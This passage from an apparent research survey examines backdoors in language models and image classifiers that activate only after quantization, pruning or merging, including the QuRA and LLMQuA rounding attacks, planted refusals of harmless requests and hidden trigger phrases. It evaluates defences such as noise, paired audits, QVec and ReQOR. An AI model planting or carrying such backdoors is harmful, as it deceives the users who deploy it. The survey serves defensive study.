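| LaCo | 80% | 5% | 8% |
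| Task Arithmetic | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| TIES | 97% | 46% | 97% |
| DARE | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Equal odds | 78% | 62% | 78% |

The safest method depends on what the attacker planted. Removing blocks with ShortGPT or LaCo cuts mentions of McDonald's to 5% but leaves compliance with unsafe requests at 95% and 80%, respectively. GGUF is the safest method against unsafe requests, with 11% compliance, but one of the worse methods against McDonald's mentions, which remain at 92%. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal therefore can't tell which method is safest.

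Randomness helps such a defender somewhat. With LaCo, the best single method, the highest rate for any of the three behaviors is 80%. Choosing between LaCo and GGUF by coin toss gives expected rates of about 46%, 49% and 43%. This is close to the best possible result, since no mix of the thirteen methods brings all three rates below about 46%.

This coin toss would be hard to use in practice. To set it up, the defender needs the success rates for this particular attacked model, and anyone who has those already knows that the model is malicious. The odds also don't transfer to other models. On the attacked Qwen3-4B models, the same toss leaves compliance with unsafe requests at about 60%.

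The thirteen methods also aren't interchangeable, because they save different amounts of memory. Removing three blocks saves about a tenth, 4-bit quantization saves around 70%, and merging saves none. Someone who needs a 4-bit model can choose only among the five quantization methods. If they pick one of those five at random with equal odds, the attack's average success rate is still 56% for unsafe requests, 78% for McDonald's and 91% for the Chinese trigger.

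Even a low figure for one method can depend on that method's settings. GPTQ's 17% for McDonald's comes from calibrating on C4, but the average across the four calibration sets that Zhan and colleagues tried was 72%.

The timing of the draw also matters. A defender who draws once and keeps the result gets one of thirteen models, seven of which mention McDonald's in at least 86% of their answers, rather than a model that advertises 62% of the time. They could instead redraw for every request, as some randomized defenses against adversarial images do, but would then have to store every version, which defeats the purpose of compressing the model. Redrawing also gives the attack more chances. If each request has a 62% chance of producing an advertisement and the draws are independent, a user who sends three requests has a 94% chance of seeing at least one.

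### Keeping the choice secret

Secrecy protects well against an attacker who has prepared for only one method. The specialized attacks on quantization rarely worked under pruning, and vice versa. The malicious adapters trained only on NF4 largely failed even under FP4.

Broader attacks can also weaken when the user picks settings that the attacker didn't simulate, as QHijack-LoRA often did when GPTQ used new calibration samples. Several attacks, including QHijack-LoRA, FAB and the standard version of *All-in-One*, stayed mostly dormant at 8 bits.

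An 8-bit format is a reasonable choice only against an attacker who expects 4-bit ones. The 2024 interval attack worked under LLM.int8() because the attacker had planned for that format, and adding outliers made *All-in-One* much stronger under a simple 8-bit method. If many users moved to 8-bit formats for safety, attackers would have good reason to target those formats.

The attacker in *All-in-One* doesn't know which method the user will choose, so the averages of 62% and 78% already reflect a secret choice. Hiding the choice more carefully wouldn't lower them.

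Cryptographers have long objected to defenses of this kind. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Only the key should need to be secret, because it is easy to change and has a huge number of possible values.

The choice of transformation works poorly as a secret key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, while a choice among thirteen methods provides less than 4 bits. The bigger problem is that an attacker who guesses the wrong transformation often succeeds anyway, whereas someone who decrypts a message with the wrong key gets nonsense. A defender who adds thousands of settings to the draw gains little if the attack works under most of them.

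People also tend to choose from a short list of transformations. Egashira and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't tell how users will quantize a model can target the most common methods, which popular software libraries include. One technique may work against several of these methods. *Widening the Gap*, for example, used outliers to attack AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF I-quants.

Choosing a method that attackers would probably overlook may not protect the defender. Low-rank compression might have seemed a sensible candidate, but it still activated *All-in-One*. Unusual methods may also run slowly or lack software support, and the defender has to accept these drawbacks whether or not the obscurity helps. Secrecy doesn't protect against an insider who knows which quantizer the organization uses.

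### Attacks inside the quantization tool

Every attack described so far happens before the user chooses a transformation. An attacker who corrupts the quantization software doesn't need to guess the choice, because the malicious code runs after the user has made it.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind called QuRA. The user gives a clean model and a small calibration set to a quantization tool in which the attacker has replaced only the code that decides how to round. The replacement code could come from a malicious package with a name similar to a real one, a dishonest company that quantizes models for others, or an employee with access to the code.

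Each weight lies between two allowed values, and the tool must round it up or down. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and the weight is 0.44. An honest tool would normally round it to 0.40. If raising this weight makes the backdoor stronger, QuRA may round it to 0.50 instead. Both results are valid quantized values, so the file looks normal. The attack works as follows:

1. Make a trigger. The code finds a small patch that already pushes the full-precision model toward the attacker's label, so that rounding has less left to do.
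2. Find the direction that helps the backdoor. For each weight, the gradient of the backdoor loss shows whether rounding up or down would lower it.
3. Find the direction that helps ordinary accuracy. This uses the calibration images without the trigger.
4. Settle the conflicts. Where the two directions agree, the code uses that direction. Where they disagree, it lets the backdoor win only for a few weights that matter a lot to the backdoor and little to accuracy.
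5. Repair the rest. The code chooses how to round the remaining weights so that each layer's outputs on clean images stay close to the original.

The code does this one layer at a time, and the backdoor's effect builds up through the network. In the last layer, it also trains the rounding directly to produce the attacker's label.

The table shows some of the results. "Honest accuracy" is the accuracy of the same model after normal quantization.

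| Model and task | Bits | Honest accuracy | Accuracy with QuRA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 53.4% | 20.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 64.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 83.6% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
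| BERT, film reviews (SST-2) | 8 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 99.2% |

The attack is usually weaker at 8 bits because the allowed values are closer together, so rounding the "wrong" way changes each weight less. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 8-bit attack on ResNet-18 succeeded only by ruining the model, which a user would notice. But the vision transformer and BERT were vulnerable even at 8 bits, so the advice to prefer 8-bit formats would not have protected them.

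The original QuRA works on small models and needs gradients, which language-model quantizers normally don't compute. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to large language models. Its code distorts the quantized weights directly so that the model treats certain words as if they meant something else. This requires only a few pairs of source and target words and no gradients. The attack reduced a moderation model's accuracy by up to 67.9% on examples it had previously classified correctly. In another scenario, it made models refuse more than 90% of targeted requests, with little average loss of general ability.

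Choosing at random can help here only if the choice is among independent suppliers. If one of three equally likely tools is corrupt and its attack always works, the attack's expected success rate is 33%. Choosing at random among three formats offered by the same corrupt tool could leave that rate at 100%. Tools from different suppliers may share a rounding library, in which case they aren't independent.

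A user who still has the full-precision model can look for this kind of tampering by comparing the weights before and after quantization, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Rounding to the nearest value never moves a weight by more than half a step, but QuRA can move it by almost a full step. This check is less clear for methods such as GPTQ, which also round away from the nearest value for legitimate reasons. Running a trusted copy of the same tool with the same data would give a better comparison.

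### Adding random noise to the weights

A defender can also add a random number to every weight before quantizing. The numbers usually come from a bell curve centered at zero, with a standard deviation σ that the defender chooses. The noise on a model with billions of weights has too many possible values for anyone to guess, so in that respect it is a much better secret than the choice of method.

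Noise works against interval attacks by pushing some weights out of their planned intervals, so those weights round to different values. Egashira and colleagues tested this on a Phi-2 model they had prepared to write insecure code once quantized.

| Noise (σ) | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, LLM.int8() | Coding score (HumanEval), LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
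| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Noise of 0.001 removed the attack without hurting the coding score. Noise of 0.0001 was too little, and 0.01 badly damaged the model.

The width of the intervals roughly explains this. Phi-2's intervals were about 0.00075 wide on average. If the weights were spread evenly within intervals of that width, noise of 0.0001 would push about 11% of them into a different interval, and noise of 0.001 about 71%. In an attacked model, the shares are probably higher, because the repair step leaves some weights at the edge of their intervals.

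Seo and colleagues found similar results with three interval-based attacks. They tested four language models and three behaviors, and averaged over three quantization methods. With noise of 0.001, the highest remaining attack success rate was 10.9%, and most were below 3%. With noise of 0.0001, the highest was 47.6%. Noise of 0.001 changed scores on the MMLU knowledge test by −2.7 to +0.7 points relative to the undefended quantized models.

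The loss of accuracy can be larger. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2B, the same amount of noise reduced mentions of McDonald's under NF4 from 89.3% to 0.07% but lowered the MMLU score from 38.9% to 30.7%.

Results on image classifiers were much more mixed. Yang and colleagues compared an image version of the interval attack with Qu-ANTI-zation, which trains the full-precision and quantized versions of a model together. The table shows accuracy on clean images, then attack success rate (ASR), for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

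| Noise (σ) | Interval attack, 8-bit | Interval attack, 4-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 8-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% / 97.3% | 92.9% / 97.3% | 86.4% / 98.7% | 67.9% / 97.9% |
| 0.0001 | 93.1% / 18.7% | 92.5% / 97.0% | 86.2% / 98.8% | 68.9% / 97.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.8% / 5.8% | 91.5% / 82.8% | 86.6% / 98.4% | 71.1% / 93.3% |
| 0.01 | 84.3% / 1.2% | 69.8% / 32.8% | 66.2% / 34.6% | 17.0% / 98.2% |

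With noise of 0.001, the attack success rate on the same network was 5.8% in one test and 93.3% in another. The interval attack was harder to remove at 4 bits, where the intervals are wider and the same noise moves fewer weights across a boundary. Qu-ANTI-zation mostly withstood any noise that left the model usable. In the last cell, the noise destroyed the classifier's accuracy but left the backdoor working.

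The best amount of noise also varied between datasets. Against 8-bit Qu-ANTI-zation on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 worked best for ResNet-18, lowering ASR from 98.2% to 25.6% with no loss of accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the same noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 58.8% to 3.3%. Noise of 0.001 lowered ASR on that dataset to 4.9% without reducing accuracy.

The researchers could pick the best noise level because they had the attack and could measure its success. A user who doesn't know what the attacker planted can measure only how much the noise harms ordinary performance. That user could add as much noise as the model tolerates, but the 4-bit results suggest that this won't always be enough.

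Noise does little against attacks that don't depend on narrow intervals. Seo and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced the average ASR of outlier injection only from 68.2% to 58.7%. In the earlier example with an outlier of 4.0, a weight of 0.05 would have to grow by about 0.24, or 240 standard deviations of the noise, to avoid rounding to zero.

Noise is a weak defense partly because it has no particular direction. Yang and colleagues tested this by correcting attacked weights with the quantization errors, and then with the same errors shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserves the size of the change but scrambles which weight gets which correction. The shuffled corrections had to be at least twice as strong to have their best effect, and even then they suppressed the attack less well.

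### Attacks that have trained on noise

Adding noise to an *All-in-One* model could also make matters worse, because noise is one of the changes that the attacker simulated in training.

FAB, which also trains on noise, is direct evidence that this can happen. Enough added noise made the finished model mention McDonald's in almost every answer. Gloaguen and colleagues added the noise to study the attack, but the model would respond the same way to noise added as a defense.

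In *All-in-One*, Zhan and colleagues report how the attacked models respond to real quantization but not to noise alone, so the danger that noise would activate the attack is an inference. When they trained the attack only on noise, the model mentioned McDonald's in 83% of answers under NF4. NF4's errors only resemble the training noise, so noise of the right size should activate this version at least as reliably.

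The size of the noise matters because the smallest changes don't activate the attack. Evans and Tanner's bound shows the same for image classifiers. In Phi-2, noise of 0.001 is about 4% of the average weight, which may be too little to activate the attack in a model like this. Noise of 0.01 is over 40% of the average weight and damages the model anyway. The attacker simulates noise between these two levels, and a defender looking for the most noise the model tolerates might choose an amount in the same range.

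Combining noise with 8-bit quantization may be especially risky. The rounding errors at 8 bits are usually too small to activate *All-in-One*, but noise added as a further precaution could make the total change large enough to do so.

Noise can also strengthen an attack that wasn't trained with it. Seo and colleagues used the contrastive attack to make Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse harmless requests after LLM.int8() quantization. The quantized model refused 54.7% of them without noise, 84.0% with noise of 0.0001 and 29.3% with noise of 0.001. In a version prepared for FP4, noise of 0.0001 raised refusals from 1.3% to 29.3%. These cases are isolated, and noise helped in many others, but the paper doesn't explain them, and they mean that a user can't assume a little noise is harmless.

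## Testing and repairing the model in the form that will run

Transformation-activated attacks depend on nobody testing the transformed model. Users can test it before relying on it because they choose the transformation method and settings, which an attacker has to guess. An intermediary who quantizes models for others can test the exact files that thousands of people will run.

### Comparing decisions before and after quantization

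Li, Zhu and colleagues, who built the malicious adapter QHijack-LoRA, also propose a test that exposes it, the paired audit. The defender collects probes, which are inputs with known correct answers, and sorts them into groups, such as safe and unsafe requests. They run each probe twice with the same adapter and prompt, once on the full-precision base and once on the quantized base they plan to use. For each group c, they then calculate

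$$H_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\mathbf{1}\big[d_{\text{full}}(x_i)\in A_i\ \text{and}\ d_{\text{quant}}(x_i)\notin A_i\big]$$

where n_c is the number of probes in the group, d is the adapter's decision on probe xᵢ, and Aᵢ is the set of acceptable decisions. H_c is the share of probes that the adapter got right before quantization and wrong afterward. An unreadable answer counts as wrong. The defender rejects the adapter if H_c exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group.

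Suppose a moderation adapter blocks 50 of 60 unsafe requests in full precision. After quantization, it blocks eight of the ten it had missed but lets through eight it used to block. Its accuracy is still 50 out of 60, so comparing accuracy scores would show no change. H_c is 8/60, or 13.3%, which is above the 12.5% tolerance that Li, Zhu and colleagues set for moderation.

The defender can run the audit using only the adapter's decisions, without knowing what the attacker is targeting or having a trusted adapter for comparison. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested it on all 15 combinations of three tasks and five quantization methods, running it 100 times for each with different batches of probes. It rejected the malicious adapter every time in 14 combinations, and 99 times out of 100 for moderation under GPTQ. It wrongly rejected the honest adapter in 4% of runs for finance and 1% for function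 calling, both under AWQ, and never in the other combinations.

These results depend on the tolerance, which was 50% for finance and function calling. A much lower tolerance could reject honest adapters, because they also make new mistakes after quantization. The honest finance adapter's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts every label equally, fell from 95.6% in full precision to 78.7% under AWQ. But a high tolerance lets weaker attacks through. Under one GPTQ setting that the attacker hadn't simulated, the malicious function-calling adapter redirected 32.8% of the targeted requests, so it would probably have passed.

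A test that measures mistakes across a large group can also miss an attack on a narrow target. The moderation test grouped all unsafe requests together, while the attacker cared about only one category, such as controlled substances. Under GPTQ, the attack succeeded on 47.7% of requests in that category. If the attack caused all the new mistakes, the category would have to make up more than a quarter of the unsafe probes for H_c to exceed 12.5%. Giving each restricted category its own group would solve this, but the defender would need more labeled probes.

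The audit detects only mistakes that quantization introduces, so it can miss a persistent backdoor. In the same study, a model with an ordinary adapter backdoor gave the attacker's answer to 94% of targeted moderation requests, both in full precision and after every kind of quantization tested. H_c would barely register this backdoor, but an ordinary accuracy check on the same probes would detect it.

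Li, Zhu and colleagues advise repeating the audit whenever the quantization settings change. Changing the calibration text, for example, raised the attack success rate (ASR) of *All-in-One* under 4-bit GPTQ from 16% to as much as 95%. Zhan and colleagues also urge people to evaluate models in the form they will deploy.

### When the final form isn't known yet

Model hubs and others who check models on users' behalf may not know how each user will change them, but they can still apply a few common transformations and test the results. This works best against the broadest attacks, because a tester is more likely to try a transformation that activates the attack.

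Zhan and colleagues prepared one Llama-3.1-8B model to mention McDonald's after any of thirteen methods, and it did so in at least 20% of answers under nine of them. Suppose a tester picks k different methods at random and counts the attack as found if any of them reaches 20%. The chance of missing it is

$$\binom{4}{k}\Big/\binom{13}{k}$$

because all k methods have to come from the four that stay below 20%. For comparison, the last column gives the chance of missing an attack that activates under only one of the thirteen.

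| Methods tested | Chance of missing the broad attack | Chance of missing an attack on one method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/13, or 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6/78, or 7.7% | 85% |
| 3 | 4/286, or 1.4% | 77% |
| 4 | 1/715, or 0.1% | 69% |

An attack that works across many methods of quantization, pruning, fine-tuning or merging can reach more users, but it is easier to find than one that affects only people who use a single method.

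The tester also needs enough prompts, but not very many. Assuming the answers are independent, 20 ordinary prompts will miss a model that advertises in 20% of its answers only about 1% of the time. If the rate is 5%, as it is after ShortGPT or LaCo pruning, 100 prompts will produce at least one advertisement more than 99% of the time. A single mention of McDonald's may not look suspicious, so it helps to compare the answers with the untransformed model's answers to the same prompts.

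Choosing the methods deliberately works better than choosing at random. NF4 quantization needs no calibration data, and it raised the ASR to at least 71% in all eight *All-in-One* models that didn't require a secret phrase. Testing each of these models once under NF4 would have found the attack. If everyone used this test, though, an attacker could train the model to behave well under NF4 and give up attacking people who use NF4.

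### What ordinary test prompts miss

A secret phrase makes testing much harder. Zhan and colleagues trained models to answer in Chinese when a prompt contains a three-word phrase. Even after a transformation, the models rarely answered in Chinese without the phrase. Llama quantized to FP4, for example, did so 96% of the time with the phrase and 0% without it.

Testing more transformations doesn't help if none of the prompts contains the trigger phrase. Guessing the phrase is impractical, because three words chosen from a list of 10,000 give a trillion combinations. A tester might get lucky, though, if part of the phrase were enough to set off the attack.

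Some attacks are hard to recognize even when the malicious behavior appears. Dardini and colleagues assume an attacker who makes malicious outputs look like the model's natural limitations and keeps standard quality scores acceptable. If a quantized translation model turns "friendly forces" into "hostile forces", it might seem to have made an ordinary mistake. Labeled probes would catch this only if they included that kind of sentence.

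A defender might be able to remove bad behavior without finding it first. Several repair methods work by looking for unusual effects of quantization, so the defender doesn't need an example of what the attacker planted.

### Changing how the weights round

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced EFRAP, an early repair for image classifiers, in *Nearest is Not Dearest*. They observed that these attacks rely on each weight rounding to the nearest allowed value, so EFRAP rounds some weights the other way. It concentrates on weights with large rounding errors, while keeping each layer's outputs on clean data close to their original values.

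Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.44 normally rounds to 0.40, an error of 0.04. Rounding it to 0.50 instead gives a slightly larger error, 0.06, in the opposite direction. Rounding 0.41 up to 0.50 would increase the error much more, from 0.01 to 0.09. Reversing the rounding of weights with large errors therefore disrupts the attack with less damage to the model. The malicious quantization tool QuRA also chooses which way to round weights, but does so to plant a backdoor.

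*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested EFRAP on Tian and colleagues' compression-activated backdoors. On an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, EFRAP lowered ASR from 99.7% to 0.6% and barely changed accuracy. It failed against the pruning-activated version, where ASR stayed at 99.4%, because pruning doesn't depend on rounding.

QVec, the repair that Yang, Tsai and Yu propose, is simpler. It quantizes the model once, calculates the shift δ = Q(W) − W, moves the original weights a little in the opposite direction, and quantizes again:

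$$W'=W-\alpha\delta,\qquad \text{final model}=Q(W')$$

With α = 0.3, the weight 0.44 has a shift of −0.04, so QVec raises it to 0.452, which rounds to 0.50. A weight of 0.42 rises only to 0.426 and still rounds to 0.40. This α changes the rounding of any weight whose error is more than about 77% of the largest possible error. If the errors are evenly spread, that is about 23% of the weights. QVec changes many of the weights that EFRAP would consider, but doesn't check which ones matter for the model's ordinary work.

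The user has to choose α. Yang, Tsai and Yu try several values, discard any that reduce ordinary performance too much and, if examples of the attack are available, pick the one with the lowest attack success rate. Most users won't have such examples. QVec also assumes that the quantization tool is trustworthy and follows a fixed rounding rule. The tests covered image classifiers and, for language models, the behaviors from the 2024 interval attack: insecure code, advertising and refusals of harmless requests.

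*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantGuard, which trains the rounding choices instead of using one fixed correction. It uses gradient descent to adjust variables that control which way the weights round. The training aims to reverse roundings with large errors while keeping the model's output probabilities the same and the weights close to their original values. QuantGuard makes these changes before quantization, so the user can run an ordinary quantization tool afterward. In tests on six language models, with the same three behaviors and the formats INT8, FP4 and NF4, it reduced the attack success rate to about the level of a clean model.

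### Restoring the full-precision outputs

ReQOR, by Seo and colleagues, leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a correction to their outputs. It treats the full-precision model as a safe reference, since a transformation-activated attack has to behave well before quantization. The method works as follows:

1. Run the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts, letting it write up to 16 tokens for each.
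2. At every weight matrix, feed the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions, and record the difference between their outputs. Using the same input keeps errors from earlier layers out of the comparison.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
4. Add a small adapter that restores the full-precision output along those directions.

For an input z, the repaired output is

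$$f_Q(z)+\big(f_F(z)-f_Q(z)\big)P$$

where f_F and f_Q are the full-precision and quantized versions of the matrix, and P keeps only the chosen directions. Suppose the full-precision output is (2.0, 1.0) and the quantized output is (1.2, 1.1). If the largest differences are in the first number, the repair restores 2.0 there and leaves 1.1 as it is. ReQOR calculates the adapter directly, without any training.

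In three test cases, restoring the top 32 directions in each matrix reduced the attack success rate to zero. Restoring 32 random directions left it at 12–85%, compared with 18–89% without repair. So the attack's effect is concentrated in a few directions, which show up even on ordinary prompts.

Seo and colleagues compared the repairs on four language models, three interval-based attacks and three behaviors, averaging each ASR over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. They also ran a smaller test on outlier injection. The table's second column gives the worst result among the interval-based attacks. The third gives the range of average changes in MMLU score, in points, relative to the unrepaired quantized models.

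| Repair | Highest ASR, interval attacks | Change in MMLU | Mean ASR, outlier injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | | 68.2% |
| QVec | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

The methods are closer against the interval attacks than the table suggests. QuantGuard's 63.0% comes from a single case, the contrastive attack that made Gemma-2-2B help with harmful requests. Its next-highest rate was 3.8%. QVec suppressed these attacks reliably but greatly reduced the models' general knowledge, perhaps because it changes so many roundings indiscriminately. Seo and colleagues used α = 0.3 throughout, so tuning it for each model might reduce this loss. Adding random noise to the weights gave comparable protection against these attacks at one noise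 level, but that level has to be chosen well.

A repair that changes the rounding can't closely restore a small weight that outlier injection has turned into zero. In the earlier example, an outlier of 4.0 made the allowed values 0.57 apart, so a weight of 0.05 became zero. The repair could choose only 0 or 0.57. ReQOR's correction isn't limited to the allowed values, so it can restore the missing effect.

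Reducing overall quantization error isn't enough to stop the attack. L²QER also adds a small correction, but only to make quantized models more accurate, and it left attack success rates as high as 60.9% on the interval attacks.

The full version of ReQOR raised the models' average size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. The same models take 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, or about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. A user with enough memory for the full version could run the 16-bit model without quantizing it and avoid the attack. The version with 32 directions takes only 2.90 GiB, so it makes more sense for most users.

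ReQOR's results suggest that it can remove a behavior that its prompts don't trigger. Its 50 prompts were all harmless, yet the repair usually stopped the quantized models from complying with harmful requests. But none of the attacks on language models in this comparison needed a secret phrase. Such a phrase might use directions that ordinary prompts hardly use, and ReQOR would then leave those directions unrepaired.

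An attacker who knew about ReQOR could train the model so that quantization has little effect on ordinary prompts. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such an adaptive attack. The randomized image defenses also looked strong until someone designed attacks specifically for them.

### Repairing a malicious adapter

A user who rejects an adapter after a paired audit may still want the skill it offers. Li, Zhu and colleagues tried three ways to repair QHijack-LoRA. They multiplied the adapter's whole correction by 0.75 or 0.5, removed the correction's smallest entries, or fine-tuned the adapter on the quantized base with up to 256 correctly labeled examples. The table gives the mean ASR over five quantization methods, then the F1 score on clean inputs.

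| Repair | Moderation | Finance | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% / 94.4% | 98.5% / 87.5% | 94.4% / 93.2% |
| Shrink to 75% | 19.3% / 94.4% | 68.3% / 85.5% | 22.7% / 98.8% |
| Shrink to 50% | 10.3% / 93.8% | 29.7% / 65.7% | 0.2% / 99.1% |
| Remove smallest 30% | 67.7% / 94.4% | 98.5% / 86.1% | 93.0% / 94.7% |
| Fine-tune on quantized base | 5.9% / 93.0% | 0.5% / 86.9% | 0.0% / 99.0% |

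Fine-tuning worked best on all three tasks. It brought the moderation adapter's attack success rate down to roughly the level of the honest adapter, which made the same mistake on 7–10% of targeted requests after quantization. But the user needs trusted labels and has to repeat the training for each quantization setting. The training examples probably have to include the kind of input the attacker targeted, which the user may not know.

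Shrinking the adapter is easier and needs no data. It worked well for function calling, but halving the finance adapter lowered its F1 score by more than 20 points and still left an attack success rate of 30%.

The same treatment could trigger a different attack. Shrinking a fine-tuned model's changes to its base is nearly the same as merging it with the base, and the attacker in *All-in-One* trains the model to turn malicious when merged. A repair also transforms the model, so the user should test the repaired model too.

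### Pruning, merging and attacks that combine them

EFRAP, QVec, QuantGuard and ReQOR all address quantization. For pruning, Yang, Xu and colleagues propose LMR, which repairs image classifiers before the user compresses them. LMR first trains a copy of the classifier to misclassify clean images. This suppresses the normal classes more than the backdoor, so the class the copy then favors is probably the attacker's target. Next, LMR retrains the original classifier so that, on clean images from other classes, the suspect class scores well below the top-scoring class. Finally, it removes the features whose links to the suspect class changed most and fine-tunes briefly to restore accuracy.

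On CIFAR-10, a pruning-activated backdoor had an ASR of 0.4% before pruning and 99.99% after the user removed half the weights. LMR reduced the ASR after pruning to 1.5% and raised the pruned classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 84.1%. It also reduced the ASR of two quantization-activated backdoors to below 0.5% and that of nine ordinary backdoors to at most 1.1%. LMR needed only a small set of clean images, not the trigger.

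Raising the suspect class's score now takes a larger change, from either a trigger or compression. This is consistent with Evans and Tanner's bound, in which the weights must change more to flip the label when the margin is larger. The method relies on a short list of classes that includes the attacker's target, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model that writes free text. For pruned language models, the closest equivalent is calibrating on refusals of harmful requests, which worked with SparseGPT but not with Wanda.

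ReQOR's calculation needs only the original and changed versions of a weight matrix, so in principle it could also repair a pruned language model. Seo and colleagues didn't try this. The repair wouldn't work the same way when pruning removes whole blocks, because no changed matrix remains to correct.

In all of these repair tests, the attacker had prepared the model for one kind of transformation. It is unknown how well any of the repairs would work on an *All-in-One* model, even if the user only quantizes it.

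Merging is the hardest case to repair because the user wants the merged model to behave differently from the one they downloaded, so restoring the original outputs would undo the merge. A defender could still adapt the paired audit by running the same probes on both original models and the merged one, then looking for questions that only the merged model got wrong. Merges of trusted models also cause some new mistakes, so the defender would need to test such merges first to learn how many to expect.
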